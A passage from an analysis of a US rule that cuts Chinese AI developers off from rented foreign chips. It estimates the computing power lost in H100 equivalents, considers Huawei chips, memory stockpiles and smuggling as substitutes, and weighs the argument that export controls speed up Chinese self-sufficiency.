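Even before losing any imported chips, China's whole AI industry has only about as much computing power as OpenAI alone, according to an estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*.

The first reactions to the rule are all about training. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of his company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Korea JoongAng Daily cites reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for data-centre space in Indonesia, and that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) might delay GLM-5.5 from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule alone probably wouldn't explain Zhipu's delay, because operators had 90 days to get a licence for existing customers, and a model due in November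 should have been almost finished by the end of that period.

Smuggled chips don't seem to make up the shortfall. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China has built several large clusters with them, including some Blackwells, but that these fall far short of what training needs (Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). According to the same report, DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If that works, it would remove a large part of the reason for calling domestic chips unfit for training, and China's 904,000 domestic H100e would count towards training as well. Success would require V5 to hold up on outside tests and to have done its main training run on Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek's failure with R2 is a reason for doubt, but it happened on older chips.

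If China has only the weaker aim of staying within a year of the American leaders, the rough estimate of a 16-month lag at the end of 2028 implies that it would miss that aim some time before then. With more ingenuity or more copying, it might still meet it.

### What shifts the answer

Warning time helps only if the state uses it to secure things the supplier can't cut off. Chinese firms had plenty of notice that they might lose access to rented chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, though the Senate has not acted on it. According to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, Nvidia had warned customers about the bill for months and said it would not sell to companies that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms.

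In November, when a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive made a crackdown look likely, Chinese companies hurried to reserve more computing capacity abroad. The rule that followed cuts off that capacity, so stockpiling smuggled chips, as HeadTopics describes traders doing, was safer.

Chinese firms have made the best use of a warning so far, by stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they bought enough for roughly 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. At the 910C's rated speed, those chips would provide about 0.8 to 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), about as much as the rented computing power China now stands to lose.

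The length of the cutoff matters most for training. If all the rented chips ran at 35% of their peak speed, losing them for six months would deprive Chinese developers of about as much computation as 11 training runs of Grok 4's size. A six-month cutoff would have little noticeable effect on domestic services.

It is unclear how long this cut will last. When BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government disagreed internally over whether to issue the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may then revise the rule.

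But even a brief cutoff would have lasting effects. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that distributors now refuse to sell to any company that rents to Chinese businesses, however little. Lenders and distributors might stay cautious even if Washington withdrew the rule in the spring, and new capacity would take time to finance and build.

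The United States needs its allies less for cutting off chips than for cutting off parts. The American rule already applies to data centres worldwide, so the United States could cut off rentals without a Malaysian or European law, although such a law would make the cutoff easier to enforce. Chinese companies are looking into renting chips in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious link to China.

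If allies keep South Korean memory out of China, Huawei drops from the top row of the replacement table to the middle one, and without Chinese substitutes for HBM it would drop further. Large-scale smuggling would have the opposite effect. In an extreme case that Epoch AI works through, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, and its output rises from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million. Epoch AI calls a flow of that size, worth more than $40 billion, implausible, but even a tenth of it would double Huawei's output.

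Whether a state can catch up after a loss depends on how fast its rivals' stock of chips grows. If the world's stock stopped growing at the 52 million H100e projected for the end of 2026, China's domestic output of 1.1 million a year would add about two percentage points to its share annually, and it would recover from the loss of its rentals within a year. A halt at TSMC or an agreement among the leading states to slow down might stop the growth. If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent pace, no plausible domestic output would be enough to catch up.

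### Self-sufficiency against timing

Critics of chip export controls say that cutting a state off only makes it independent sooner. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the main effect of the controls since 2022 has been faster adoption of Chinese equipment and products. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, also from CSIS, adds that the controls prompted an all-out Chinese state effort with some startling results, while American and allied firms lost revenue that pays for research.

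Defenders of the controls reply that China's push for semiconductor self-sufficiency began long before them. Asia Society dates it to 2014 and says that the controls forced Chinese firms to use inferior substitutes during a critical period. It also says that SMIC's best process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing will keep subsidising its own industry whether or not sales are allowed this year, because it knows that Washington could restrict chips at any time.

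The two sides are partly discussing different controls, and controls on equipment work differently from controls on computing power. When Chinese factories can't buy foreign machines, Chinese toolmakers gain customers they would otherwise never have had, and they learn from them. The CSIS evidence mostly covers this effect. When Chinese laboratories can't rent Nvidia chips, they turn to Huawei, which already sells everything it can make. Its prices rose sharply in autumn 2026 because memory was short. More buyers can't quickly increase Huawei's output, though they may improve its software, as DeepSeek's engineers would if they got V5 to train on its chips.

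The absorption sum shows how large the acceleration would have to be. Suppose that losing its rentals made China's chip industry produce 20% more than it otherwise would, or 220,000 H100e a year on top of 1.1 million. Making up for the lost 1.03 million would take

1,026,000 ÷ 220,000 ≈ 4.7 years.

With 50% more output, replacing the lost rentals would take 1.9 years. But the rentals would have grown too. CNA cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that remote access could provide about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2027. With a home stock of about 3.8 million H100e by then, that third would be about 1.9 million H100e. Replacing it would take almost nine years with 20% more output and more than three years with 50% more.

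Within two or three years, China would almost certainly lose more computing power from a cutoff of rented chips than it would gain from any resulting speedup in domestic chip production. The argument that a cutoff backfires is much stronger over a longer period. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year. At that rate, it could replace the million rented ones in three to five weeks.

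How much a temporary loss matters depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asks whether transformative AI will come within two or three years or take a decade or more. If it takes a decade, ICLE argues, China may reach self-sufficiency in the meantime and the controls will have been counterproductive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* is closer to the other view. It says that the controls were always about advanced AI, and that chips matter because training needs so many of them, about 25,000 for GPT-4 and possibly millions for a single model by 2030. Four years after losing its rentals, China's entire domestic stock would be only 3.3 to 5.6 million H100e.

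A delay of a year or so is decisive only if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage, such as by using its models to speed up its own research until the follower can no longer catch up. Otherwise, the state that lost its chips would reach the same capability later, at greater cost and with an industry that nobody could cut off. Nobody has shown that a leader could gain such an advantage, or how long a lead it would need.

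A supplier can also use most of this leverage only once. If it closes the rentals in 2027, it can no longer threaten to close them in 2029, when they would probably have been larger. However, China would by then have found it easier to replace the same number of chips.
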